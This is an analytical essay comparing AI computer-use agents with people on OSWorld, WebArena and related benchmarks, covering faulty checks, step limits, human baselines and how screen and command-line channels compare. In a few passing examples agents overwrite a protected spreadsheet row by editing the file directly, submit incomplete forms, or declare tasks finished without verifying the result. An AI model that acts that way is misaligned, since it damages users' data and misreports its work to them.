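Abhyankar and colleagues also compared 16 agents with a short sequence of steps for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks. Two computer science students worked out these sequences, partly from answers in online forums, and checked that each one succeeded. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but mostly ruled out scripts, except in operating-system tasks, because they considered scripts too hard for a typical user. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored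 28.2% when extra steps reduced the credit for each success.

The students' sequences are a best case. Ordinary people also open wrong menus and undo mistakes, and nobody timed them on the tasks. The step ratios therefore show that agents were inefficient, but not that they took more steps than a typical user would.

The students also grouped actions that a person can carry out after one look at the screen, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. Grouping cut the average spreadsheet sequence from 13.6 steps to 5.9. An agent that grouped its actions this way could make less than half as many planning calls without reasoning or controlling the mouse any better.

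All these timings come from agents of mid-2025 or earlier, none of which completed half of OSWorld's tasks, so the 12-minute figure may not reflect the speed of agents in late 2026.

### Does speed count as skill?

An agent can be faster than a person because it enters commands more quickly, handles many items with one command, or runs as many copies at once. Researchers should distinguish between these advantages.

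Korzekwa argues against giving credit for quick input, because computers were already known to be fast and people who want to understand progress in AI care more about whether it makes better decisions. Professional StarCraft players, however, train for years to become fast, and nobody discounts their victories for it. But the designers made the game for human hands, and Vinyals and colleagues note that removing the physical limits changes the nature of the game. AlphaStar's reliance on one perfectly executed attack suggests that speed can even replace strategy. For a test of cognitive skill, Korzekwa's argument seems right to me, but only for input.

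An agent can finish a task sooner because it plans faster or because its interface lets it act faster. Total time doesn't separate the two, so testers do better to count actions as well as seconds, as METR's explanation of the agents' lead implies.

Handling many items with one command more plausibly counts as cognitive skill. A spreadsheet script, for example, works only if the agent has found a rule that fits every cell, and a wrong rule would spoil the whole table.

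The size of the agent's lead in time is much weaker evidence of understanding. Going from 40 blanks to 400 makes that lead roughly ten times as long, although the problem is no harder to understand. Letting people write scripts too would remove this effect for those who can program. The rest would still be slow, and testers would have to decide whether programming is part of the skill they want to measure. METR avoids this difficulty by hiring professionals for tasks that are mostly programming anyway.

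Parallel copies are the hardest case. A hundred copies of a model can try a hundred approaches, but so could a hundred people if the rules allowed it. ICPC limits teams to three because extra people help. If model runs count as team members, a contest between three students and an unknown number of runs compares team size as well as ability.

The argument for giving an agent credit is that it still has to recognise the right answer among its candidates. OpenAI's system did this well on 11 problems, solving each with its first submission. It could test programs before submitting them, but it had to work out for itself what to test. On the hardest problem, the judge rejected eight submissions before accepting one, so the judge did part of the selection. Outside contests, an agent often has no judge to check its answers, for example when it writes a business plan.

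Ginsburg's smaller model scored 291 points without repeated attempts and 468 with them. The higher score matters to a company that can afford to run many copies. The lower one is more useful for comparing the model's reasoning with one student's, though even that student can write a program, test it and try again.

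## What do agent and human scores on computer-use benchmarks measure?

Most computer-use benchmarks report how many tasks an agent completes, not how fast it works. In 2024, people completed 72.36% of the tasks on OSWorld and the best agent completed 12.24%. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% using only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Agents have become much better at these tasks, but whether they are now better than people at using a computer depends on what the tasks require, how many steps the agents may take and who the people were.

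### How OSWorld tests an agent

OSWorld runs each task in a *virtual machine*, a complete simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state. A setup program downloads and opens the files the task needs, so an agent often starts partway through someone's work.

The agent then gets a short written instruction and a view of the screen. It writes code to move the mouse or press keys, and the virtual machine runs the code and returns a new view. This repeats until the agent declares the task finished, declares it impossible or reaches the step limit.

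Afterwards a checking program looks at the final state of the computer. Depending on the task, it might open the saved spreadsheet, read the browser's cookies or inspect a program's settings. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 checking functions for the 369 tasks. A finished task usually earns one point, but some tasks allow partial credit.

Thirty of the tasks are impossible, for example because the software lacks the requested feature, and an agent earns the point by saying so. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score 8.1%, more than any agent that Xie and colleagues tested on screenshots alone.

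### From 12% to 86%

The 12.24% came from GPT-4 reading an accessibility tree. The best agent that had only screenshots scored 5.8%. Claude Fable 5 also worked from screenshots, so it is fairer to compare its 86.0% with the 5.8%.

About half of that rise happened in the last year of the period. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's official results, lists these scores for Anthropic's models working from the screen alone:

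| Model | Date of result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

The first listed result above the human score came in December 2025 from Agent S3, which could also run code and made ten attempts at each task. Agents that used only the screen passed the human score in April 2026. The highest score in August was 90.2%, for the Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can run code.

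Most of these results come from a single run. Scores from two runs of H Company's Holo3 model had a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Claude Opus 5, the next-best model on the screen-only list, scored 83.4%, and the gap between its score and Claude Fable 5's could be mostly luck.

The tasks also changed during these years. In July 2025 the research group behind OSWorld released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months on about 300 problems that users had reported. Some websites had begun to block agents or show them CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out. The site speedtest.net had removed an export function that one task relied on. Some instructions were unclear. "Fill all blank cells" could mean every empty cell or only those in a certain range, so the spreadsheet task now names the range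 B1:E30. Some checks also rejected good solutions. The group had marked it as impossible to customise the background in VS Code, a code editor, until models did it with an extension.

XLANG Lab reports that it mostly changed the checks and left the instructions alone where it could. Epoch AI, however, found that the release changed most of the instructions, and that another 10% have changed since. Either way, agents can now earn points on tasks that used to be broken. These repairs can't explain most of the rise in agents' scores, because people completed 72% of the tasks before the repairs, so faults in the tasks themselves can't have made more than 28% impossible. Websites that blocked agents but not people may have made more tasks impossible for agents, but only about 10% of the tasks use live web data.

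### What the tasks require

Epoch AI audited the benchmark when the leading agents scored almost 70%. One reviewer sorted every task, and a second checked a random sample. About 15% of the tasks, such as forcing a frozen program to close from the command line, need only a terminal. In another 30%, including the spreadsheet task, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the work in the GUI.

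An agent restricted to the screen, mouse and keyboard can still run scripts by opening a terminal window and typing them in. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages for handling tables, although its harness had no tool for running code. Xie and colleagues included the computer's password in their agents' instructions, in case a command needed it.

Because a terminal can do much or all of the work in 45% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5's score of 86.0% doesn't mean that it can do 86% of tasks with menus and buttons. But if the audit's percentages still hold for the current version of the benchmark, the model must have completed at least roughly three quarters of the tasks that depend heavily on the GUI. Even if it completed all of the 45%, it would still need 41 points from the other 55%, so scripts alone can't account for the score.

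About 10% of the tasks had serious errors at the time of the audit. For one spreadsheet task, the stored answer was 24.93, while Epoch AI calculated 25.27. The instructions for a car rental task specify cars "from the 10th to the 11th", but the check also requires a pick-up time of noon. Other checks are too lenient. In one task, the user asks the agent to zoom out a little because the spreadsheet cells are too big, but the check accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

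The first kind of error lowers scores and the second raises them, so an agent could score above 90%. But near 90%, one agent may score higher than another only because it happened to match more of the faulty checks.

Unclear instructions are different because handling them takes some skill. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the boxes are grouped. One of Epoch AI's reviewers considered the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended reading. They noticed that the better a person knew the conventions for slides, images or code, the less often an instruction seemed ambiguous. An agent that guesses well is inferring what the user left unsaid. That inference is part of cognitive skill as defined here, but it has little to do with operating the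 program.

Epoch AI reasons that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the tasks, since people completed the other 72%. But people surely guessed right on some ambiguous tasks, so that limit is too low.

The final check also doesn't show how an agent reached the result. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses language models to judge whether an agent has met each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% this way, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The difference may come partly from runs where the agent passed a lenient final check without doing all the work, and partly from legitimate shortcuts that skip an expected subgoal. Dong also found that some models still make clicking mistakes and take actions that serve no subgoal.

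### How step limits change a score

Testers have to stop an agent somewhere, and where they stop it can matter as much as which model they test. The official results include several models that worked from the screen alone under three different limits:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
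| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose 20 points when the step limit increased from 15 to 100, with no change to the model or the interface. Someone who saw only the 15-step score would have concluded that the model was well below the human score, even though many of its failures were runs that the tester had cut short.

Interface friction can't explain all 20 points, even though clicking takes more steps than a script. According to Epoch AI, half of the tasks need no more than about six actions, and only 12% need more than 20. Those long tasks can account for at most 12 of the 20 points. The other eight or more must come from tasks that a careful user could finish in 20 actions or fewer, so on those tasks the agent was either working inefficiently or recovering from mistakes.

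The two older Claude models gained nothing from having more than 50 steps. Extra steps help only if an agent can notice a mistake and try something else. A step limit therefore restricts both agents that need many clicks and agents that need several attempts to understand the program, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Xie and colleagues mention no comparable limit for people.

### Who were the people?

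The 72.36% comes from computer science students with basic computer skills who had never used the programs or seen the tasks. In describing the test, Xie and colleagues do not say how many students took part, whether they were paid or how much time they were allowed.

The figure equals 267 of the 369 tasks, and the results for each program also work out to whole numbers of tasks, so apparently one student tried each task once. With so few attempts, chance could move the overall score by four or five points in either direction. The results for single programs are even less certain because each covers fewer tasks. The students completed 81% of the tasks in Impress, which makes slides, 62% in Calc, and 47% (seven of 15) in the e-mail program Thunderbird.

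The students' median time was 112 seconds, and some tasks took 15 minutes or more. They completed 85% of the tasks that took under a minute and 50% of those that took over three minutes. Long tasks are probably harder, but a student who is stuck also takes longer, so the 50% figure partly reflects grouping the tasks by how long they took.

Epoch AI suspects that many of the long times came from students learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP, an image editor. These students faced what Hutchins and colleagues call a wide "gulf of execution." A regular user of GIMP would have spent less time looking for the right menu and might have failed less often.

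Nobody analysed why the students failed. Xie and colleagues mention only that people often make careless mistakes in repetitive work such as copying and pasting. Epoch AI assumes the causes were a mix of unclear instructions, faulty tasks and students who did not care enough to finish a tedious job. The cause matters because a bored student might well have finished the task for a manager, but nobody can reliably pass a task whose stored answer is wrong.

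*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced an earlier benchmark, gives somewhat better information about its human test. The benchmark has 812 tasks, such as finding out when the user last bought shampoo, set in working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing a shop. The best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170, taking 110 seconds per task on average.

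Zhou and colleagues also reviewed recordings of the students' failures. In half of them, the student had misread the request, given an incomplete answer or left the task partly done. One student, for example, gave the distance of a journey instead of the travel time. These failures look more like lapses of attention than trouble with the website. In the other half, the students strayed further from the task.

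The students used a normal browser, while the agent read an accessibility tree in which every element had a number, so it could click a button by giving its number. This removed most of the grounding problem for the agent. The students received nearly the same guidelines as the agents, including advice to stop if a task was impossible. GPT-4's score of 14.41% comes from a version without that advice. With the advice, it scored only 11.70%, because it gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible.

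Human scores on the same benchmark can also differ. Xie and colleagues gave 100 WebArena tasks to their own students, who completed 88%. The two groups' scores differ by ten points, although both groups studied computer science. The different task samples may explain much of the gap, but a reader who knew only one score could be misled about how close an agent was to human performance.

*Standards for human baselines*

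*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what a report should include about a human baseline: the number of people, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Computer-use benchmarks need the same information, but OSWorld provides only some of it.

METR uses a very different baseline for its software tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary mean.

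| | OSWorld | WebArena | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Computer science students | Five computer science graduate students | Skilled professionals |
| Knowledge of the work | New to the programs | Sites resemble familiar ones | Skilled in the field, new to the project |
| Tasks attempted | 369, apparently once each | 170 of 812 | Most of the tasks |
| Channel compared with the best agent at launch | Different | Different | Generally the same |
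| Human result | 72.36% completed | 78.24% completed | Average time of successful attempts |

These contractors lack a colleague's context, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and its times are probably longer than a colleague would need. Leaving out failed attempts may shorten the times, if the people who gave up would have taken longest.

Matching the instructions and tools removes much of the interface friction from the comparison, but not unfamiliarity. METR's contractors at least know their tools, unlike the students who did OSWorld's tasks, so the contractors' times are a better guide to the difficulty of the work.

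### What does it mean to score above the human baseline?

Claude Fable 5 completed 86% of OSWorld's tasks, a larger share than students who were using the programs for the first time. The tasks are mostly short and realistic, such as adding page numbers to a document, and completing that many is useful in itself, but it is much harder to say how far the model is ahead of people.

The students attempted the original tasks, but XLANG Lab kept their score as the human figure when it released the repaired version on which the model was tested. The students failed 102 of the 369 tasks. If the repairs would have let them pass a quarter of those, they would now score about 79%, and if half, 86%, level with Claude Fable 5. The true share is unknown and could be less than a quarter.

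Practice also gave the agents an advantage. XLANG Lab attributed the success of the leading models in 2025 mainly to training on large collections of recorded human computer use. It would be fairer to compare a model trained this way with someone who uses the programs every week.

People can also do far better than 72% under easier conditions. The two students who worked for Abhyankar and colleagues could consult online forums, and they found a solution to every task. This is weak evidence of how an office worker would do at the first attempt, but it shows that most of the original students' failures were not due to any limit on what people can do with the software.

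The score also doesn't measure how well the agent would do at larger jobs. Epoch AI describes most of the tasks as small parts of a longer activity, each of which would take a person only a few minutes. An agent could be excellent at these tasks and still lose track of what it was doing during the longer activity.

### Longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0*, the benchmark's second version, came out in June 2026 with much longer tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled user about 1.6 hours at the median. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, collects receipts from e-mail, matches them to bank charges and finds the employee's details in an old report. During the task, a new e-mail arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it before submitting.

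Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. The strict score counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. At release, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

There is no human success rate to compare with the 20.6%. Two annotators completed every task from start to finish, partly to make sure that it was possible, and the 1.6 hours is based on their times. Their success does not independently measure how often people succeed, because the developers removed tasks that remained infeasible.

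*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to losing track of constraints, missing information, guessing and skipping checks, rather than to problems with clicking or coding. In a purchasing task, a chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was busy with another request, and the agent kept following the old rule. In an application for a visa document, weaker agents submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for the missing financial evidence. Each model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

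These are failures of cognitive skill as defined here. However, the evidence comes from people and programs examining records of the runs, not from an experiment that changed the interface and kept the task the same. Some of the failures could instead be due to interface friction. For example, an agent working from screenshots sees the screen only at intervals, so it may have less chance than a person to notice a new message.

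Other failures are clearly friction. On a booking site, a moving pop-up covers part of the page. The agent finds the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. People close the pop-up easily. Of the tasks that should take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. The paper attributes this mainly to tasks that need quick reactions or a careful look at images and video.

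The agents also did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and neither completed any that take longer than 163 minutes.

The step limit has an even larger effect on OSWorld 2.0 than on the original benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives partial scores at 150 steps of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. At 500 steps the two were almost equal, at 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5 could send several actions in each step, while Claude Opus 4.7 sent one at a time and needed an average of 318 steps per task. Most of its deficit at 150 steps came from how the harness counted and limited its actions. When the testers let Claude Opus 4.7 send several actions at once, its partial score stayed about the same, but it completed 18.2% of the tasks instead of 13.9%.

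Agents often avoid the GUI even on these tasks, which the developers designed around it. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, and Claude Opus 4.7 spent 37%. The two models bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs, and some runs failed as a result. In one, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file directly to add purchases and overwrote a protected row. An office worker would probably have used the spreadsheet program, where the protected row was in plain view.

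Scores have risen since June, although the official leaderboard had not changed by early September. A Steel.dev leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7% of the tasks completed and a partial score of 77.9%. Anthropic used modified tasks and grading, so the result is not directly comparable with the 20.6%. An agent called Simular Sai completed 28.25% of the tasks at $15.70 per task, compared with about $72 for Claude Opus 4.8 in June. GPT-6 Astra had a partial score of 72.6% on an offline subset of the tasks.

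The gap between an agent's partial score and its completion rate is a clue to how it fails. Claude Fable 5.1 had a partial score of 77.9% and completed 41.7% of the tasks. If it missed checkpoints at random, it would pass all 27 in a typical task only about once in 850 attempts (0.779 to the power of 27), so its misses must be concentrated in the tasks it didn't complete. This would happen if a single missed message or wrong assumption early in a task spoiled many later checkpoints, but also if a few programs were too hard for the agent to operate.

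## Does the same agent do better through an API than through the screen?

The same agent does not reliably do better through an API. In 2024, an agent completed about twice as many web tasks through APIs as it did by browsing the pages. In most later experiments that tested one model both ways, the model did better through the screen, once by 35 points. In the most recent experiment, from November 2026, the choice of API or screen made little difference.

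To measure how a channel affects an agent's success, researchers give the agent the same task twice, with the same starting point and final check. In one run it can use only the screen, and in the other only an API, a set of tools or a command line. Any difference in success should come from the channel, but in practice it also depends on which operations the commands cover, whether the check treats both channels alike, who chose the tasks and how well the model can use a screen.

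### Missing commands

Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Beyond Browsing*, using WebArena's website tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o completed 14.8% of the tasks by browsing, 29.2% by calling the sites' APIs and 38.9% when it could do either. Adding browsing to the APIs raised the completion rate by almost ten percentage points, which suggests that the APIs did not cover everything the tasks required.

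A year later, *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite order. The study set 201 tasks in ten open-source programs, such as VS Code and the flashcard program Anki, and gave the agent five minutes for each attempt. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, the agent completed 70.65% of the tasks through the GUI, 53.23% with MCP tools alone and 75.12% with both. The GUI agent could also run shell commands, which may have raised its completion rate.

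Yan and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. Their percentages work out to these numbers of failed tasks:

| Cause of failure | GUI | MCP tools | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited reasoning | 43 | 45 | 41 |
| Missing or faulty MCP tools | 0 | 50 | 3 |
| Time limit | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Clicking or finding elements | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The number of failures from limited reasoning hardly depends on the channel. The MCP agent fell behind because it failed another 50 tasks due to problems with its tools, and in 46 of those the tools didn't cover what the task needed. If it had completed all 46, it would have scored about 76%, roughly the same as the agent with both channels. The agent with both channels completed nine more tasks than the GUI agent and ran out of time on ten fewer, so the tools seem to have saved time rather than reduced the reasoning needed. However, "limited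 reasoning" is a broad label and may include some trouble with unfamiliar programs.

Tools were more useful on long tasks, where one tool call can replace several clicks. On tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, the GUI agent completed 90% and the MCP agent 63%. On tasks that take more than ten steps, the GUI agent completed 36%, the MCP agent 40% and the agent with both 51%.

### 440 matched tasks

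The most careful comparison on desktop software is *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026), which assembled 440 tasks in 18 programs, including a spreadsheet, an audio editor and a web browser. Many of the original instructions specified which menus to use, so the researchers rewrote them to describe only the result. They also dropped tasks that made sense in only one interface and added others where the set had become unbalanced.

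The screen agents received screenshots and could click, drag, scroll and type, but they could not open a terminal. The command-line agents used CLI-Anything, a project that packages desktop programs as sets of typed commands called skills. These agents could read files and look up commands in the shell, but they had to make every change with a supplied command, so they could not use a Python script to fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet. This restriction was meant to compare the channels without also testing how well each model writes code.

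The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 48.2%. This comparison understates the gap between the channels, because GPT-5.5 is the newer model. GPT-5.4 completed only 24.3% with commands, about 35 points less than through the screen. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 55.9% through the screen and 24.3% with commands, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 49.1% and 25.2%.

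GPT-5.4 was faster with commands, taking 254 seconds per task compared with 456 seconds through the screen. Some of the difference may come from giving up early, since command-line agents were instructed to declare a task infeasible if they found no suitable command.

### Adding the missing commands

Zhou and colleagues then asked how much of the shortfall came from gaps in the commands. For each program, they had Codex with GPT-5.5 compare the checking code with the code behind the commands and judge, for every check, whether the commands could reliably produce the required result. The model judged that they could for 37.6% of the checks.

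GPT-5.5 completed 48.2% of the tasks, so the 37.6% figure is not a limit on the score. That figure covers every check available for a program, however many tasks use it, and a command too narrow to count as reliable may still be good enough for a particular task. GPT-5.5 also completed twice as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the same commands, so GPT-5.4 must have failed many tasks that the commands allowed.

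Next, GPT-5.5 added or repaired commands until they could satisfy every check, and updated the instructions for using them. The researchers inspected and approved each stage. When GPT-5.5 attempted the 440 tasks again with these commands, it completed 69.3%, ten percentage points more than the best screen agent.

Zhou and colleagues call this an upper bound because the repairs began from the checks. When GPT-5.5 wrote the new commands, it had information about which details of a drawing would be checked, and it tested the commands against the same checks. A developer writing commands for a drawing program wouldn't have that information. The commands might be much less complete for tasks outside the benchmark. The repairs may also have made the tasks easier to understand, since a manual that describes the operations being checked hints at what to do.

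The 69.3% bound applies only to this model using these commands. A better model, or an agent that can write its own code, could score higher. Even after the repairs, the agent failed 31% of the tasks. The commands could satisfy every check, so the agent must often have chosen the wrong ones or combined them badly.

### Which work suits which channel?

The two channels had very different strengths. The table gives the share of tasks completed by GPT-5.4 through the screen and by GPT-5.5 with the original and the repaired commands:

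| Type of work | Screen | Original commands | Repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Game development | 84.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Communication | 70.0% | 50.0% | 95.0% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Video and streaming | 60.5% | 60.5% | 86.8% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
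| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Visual design | 47.1% | 54.9% | 66.7% |
| CAD and 3D | 46.9% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |

Agents did better through the screen on tasks where visible controls guide the user through the steps. One task was to add a track of chapter labels to an audiobook in Audacity. Screen agents did this through the program's menus. Command-line agents failed because the supplied commands did not reliably save the labels in the project file.

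Command-line agents did better than screen agents when the result was a structure that commands could describe directly, even if the task looked visual. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system, with named pages, labelled boxes and connecting lines. Command-line agents created each element with a command. Screen agents had to place and label everything by hand, and they ran out of steps with most of the diagram missing.

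The repairs helped most with notes and references, where the score rose from 22% to 82%. They had no effect on the web tasks. The scores for spreadsheets and documents fell, but only by two and three tasks respectively, which could easily be chance. The command-line agents' weak spreadsheet scores are little evidence of how an ordinary coding agent would handle a spreadsheet, because the rules forbade the short scripts that can fill a column well.

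### How agents fail in each channel

Zhou and colleagues read 80 failed runs from the best agent in each channel and attributed 94% of the command-line failures to commands that were missing or did not work as documented. In one run, the agent had to relabel four objects in the 3D design program FreeCAD. It tried a command that could not read FreeCAD's own file format, found no alternative, and declared the task infeasible.

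Sometimes the commands left out information that the screen would have shown. One task was to change Audacity's default sample format, which a person selects from a list in the preferences. The commands didn't expose this preference, so the agent guessed which line of the settings file controlled it and changed a plausible but wrong one.

For the screen agent, 61% of the failures came from carrying out a procedure wrongly, such as skipping a confirmation or stopping too soon. The other 39% came from not finding the right control. In another Audacity task, the agent created three labels at the right times and opened the export dialog, then declared the task finished without checking for the exported file, which did not exist.

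The researchers acknowledge that these categories overlap, since an agent that can't find a menu may not know the procedure. They tried to separate the two by giving GPT-5.4 step-by-step instructions for 176 of the tasks, including menu paths and the buttons to press in each dialog. These instructions should have removed most of the "gulf of execution" that Hutchins and colleagues describe.

The instructions cut the average time from 397 to 315 seconds, but the share of completed tasks rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task. Not knowing the menus therefore slowed the agent but barely lowered its success rate. It more likely failed because it clicked in the wrong place or lost track of what it had already done, as people with good written instructions sometimes do.

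### Checks that expect a mouse

Comparing the two channels is fair only if the final check accepts good work from both. Another FreeCAD task in *GUI vs. CLI* is to add a sphere with a radius of 15 mm and change its label to "Planet". FreeCAD gives each object an internal name as well as a label. When a person adds a sphere through the menus, the program sets the internal name to "Sphere". The command-line agent created an object with the internal name "Planet". The check looked for an object with the internal name "Sphere", so it marked the name, type, radius and label all wrong.

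The instruction never mentions internal names, and the agent missed a convention that the GUI applies without the user noticing. The researchers count this as an error in reconstructing the program's defaults, but that is debatable, because someone who only wanted a sphere labelled "Planet" might well have been satisfied.

Agents can do much worse without the screen when the benchmark was built for it. *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) describes a test of two coding agents on OSWorld-Verified, with the usual instructions but no special software for controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 54.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 scored 49.9%. The same two models had scored 78.7% and 78.0% when working through the screen.

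An audit then raised the coding agents' scores by about 18 points each, to 71.8% and 68.5%. This suggests that the benchmark's checks had rejected a lot of acceptable work, probably because they relied on traces a GUI leaves behind. For example, a check that saves the open document before inspecting it could overwrite a change an agent had made directly to the file.

The audit reduced the screen's lead from 25 points to 7 for GPT-5.5, and from 28 to about 10 for Claude Opus 4.7. The real lead may be somewhat larger, because the screen scores were not audited and the screen agents must also have lost some tasks to faulty checks.

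Even so, the coding agents completed about 70% of OSWorld's tasks by the audited count, although Epoch AI had judged that a terminal can do much or all of the work in only 45% of them. The agents must therefore also have found ways to avoid the menus in many tasks that seem to depend on them.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32 points lower than it did through the screen when it had to use the CLI-Anything commands, and about 10 points lower when it could write its own code. The tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it fits the idea that the handicap is being restricted to a fixed list of commands, rather than typing commands at all.

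Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing checks that don't depend on which interface the agent uses. Yan and colleagues watched for events inside each program, such as the function call that adds an item. These events happen whether the agent clicks a button or calls a tool.

### Tasks chosen to favour one channel

The choice of tasks can determine which channel looks better. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Android phones. Its command-line agents never saw the screen and controlled the phone through the Android Debug Bridge, a tool that lets developers send typed commands to the phone.

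On AndroidWorld, an established set of 116 phone tasks, the best command-line agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, scored 71.8%. The best screen agent that the researchers ran themselves, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, scored 69.3%. On MobileWorld, where tasks are longer and more often involve several apps, the same two agents scored 51.9% and 43.2%.

Gu and colleagues then wrote 45 new types of task that are poorly suited to touchscreens, such as deleting every installer file in the downloads folder, listing all expenses above the user's average, and finding out whether anyone sent a text during yesterday's meetings. Three command-line agents completed 61% to 69% of these tasks, while three screen agents completed 22% to 33%. The command-line agents led by 27 to 47 percentage points, depending on the pair compared.

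The gap between Claude Code and GUI-Owl grew from 2.5 points on AndroidWorld to 36 points on the new tasks. Neither agent changed, so the choice of tasks accounts for the whole increase.

The new tasks may still be fair. Three people rated how realistic they were, and many phone owners would like to know which apps can see their location. Gu and colleagues argue that the older benchmarks have the opposite bias, because their designers started from what people do on a screen and left out tasks that are tedious to do there. How much weight each kind of task deserves depends on how often people would ask for it, which neither set measures.

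The gap of 27 to 47 points also doesn't measure what the same agent would gain by switching from the screen to the command line. Most of the command-line agents used leading commercial models, while the screen agents used open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The gap might be much smaller if Claude Opus 4.7 worked through the screen as well. It probably wouldn't disappear, because the screen agents completed at most 11% of the tasks that combine several apps, and an agent that sees one screen at a time has to remember what was in the other apps.

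The phone study also found that some tasks can't be done with commands alone. With help from language models, the researchers tried to find command sequences for all the older tasks, and succeeded for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 (88.8%) and 86.3% of MobileWorld's. Most of the others need something that only the screen, camera or microphone provides, such as reading a photographed receipt, drawing freehand or recording sound. A few require details that appear only inside an app, such as the total in a shopping basket.

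Another test kept the model and channel the same and changed only the form of the commands. Agents first had to write raw shell commands, then were also given four simple tools for finding, reading and writing files and for querying databases. With the tools, GPT-5.3 Codex improved from 49% to 63% in one harness and from 50% to 62% in another, while the other models' scores changed by less than two points. GPT-5.3 Codex had often mishandled quotation marks in raw commands, and the tools handled these automatically. Interface friction therefore explained part of its low score, even though it didn't use a screen.

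### Choosing between channels

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent with both channels does not always do as well as an agent with one, though it should if it knows when to use each. More than a thousand people set their own computer tasks and judged the results. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, got 41.8% of these tasks right, while Claude Sonnet 4, working through the screen, got 52.0%. On OSWorld-Verified, CoAct-1 had scored 60.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4's official score was only 43.9%.

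CoAct-1 did well on technical jobs such as debugging. But Wang and colleagues report that on everyday tasks it too often wrote code where a few clicks would have been better. Real requests also tend to be vaguer than benchmark tasks, so a script may have no clear result to produce.

CoAct-1's figure comes from only 110 votes, and the two agents use different models. The judging may also have favoured clicking, because users watched a recording of each agent's screen. Mistakes made in code did not appear there, and correct work done in code could have been just as hard to see.

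### Better use of the screen

Agents have also become much better at working through a screen, and that alone should reduce the advantage of an API. The screen-only scores that Yutori lists for Anthropic's models nearly doubled in about a year.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, argue that the strongest agents no longer do better through an API than through the screen. Their earlier *Programming with Pixels* (2025) tested computer-use agents on software engineering and found that those using only the screen lagged far behind those with APIs made for the task. An updated version found that the gap was narrowing from one generation of Claude to the next. Aggarwal and Welleck also cite *ApprenticeBench* (2026), a benchmark from NeoCognition, on which the strongest agents did at least as well through GUIs as through APIs.

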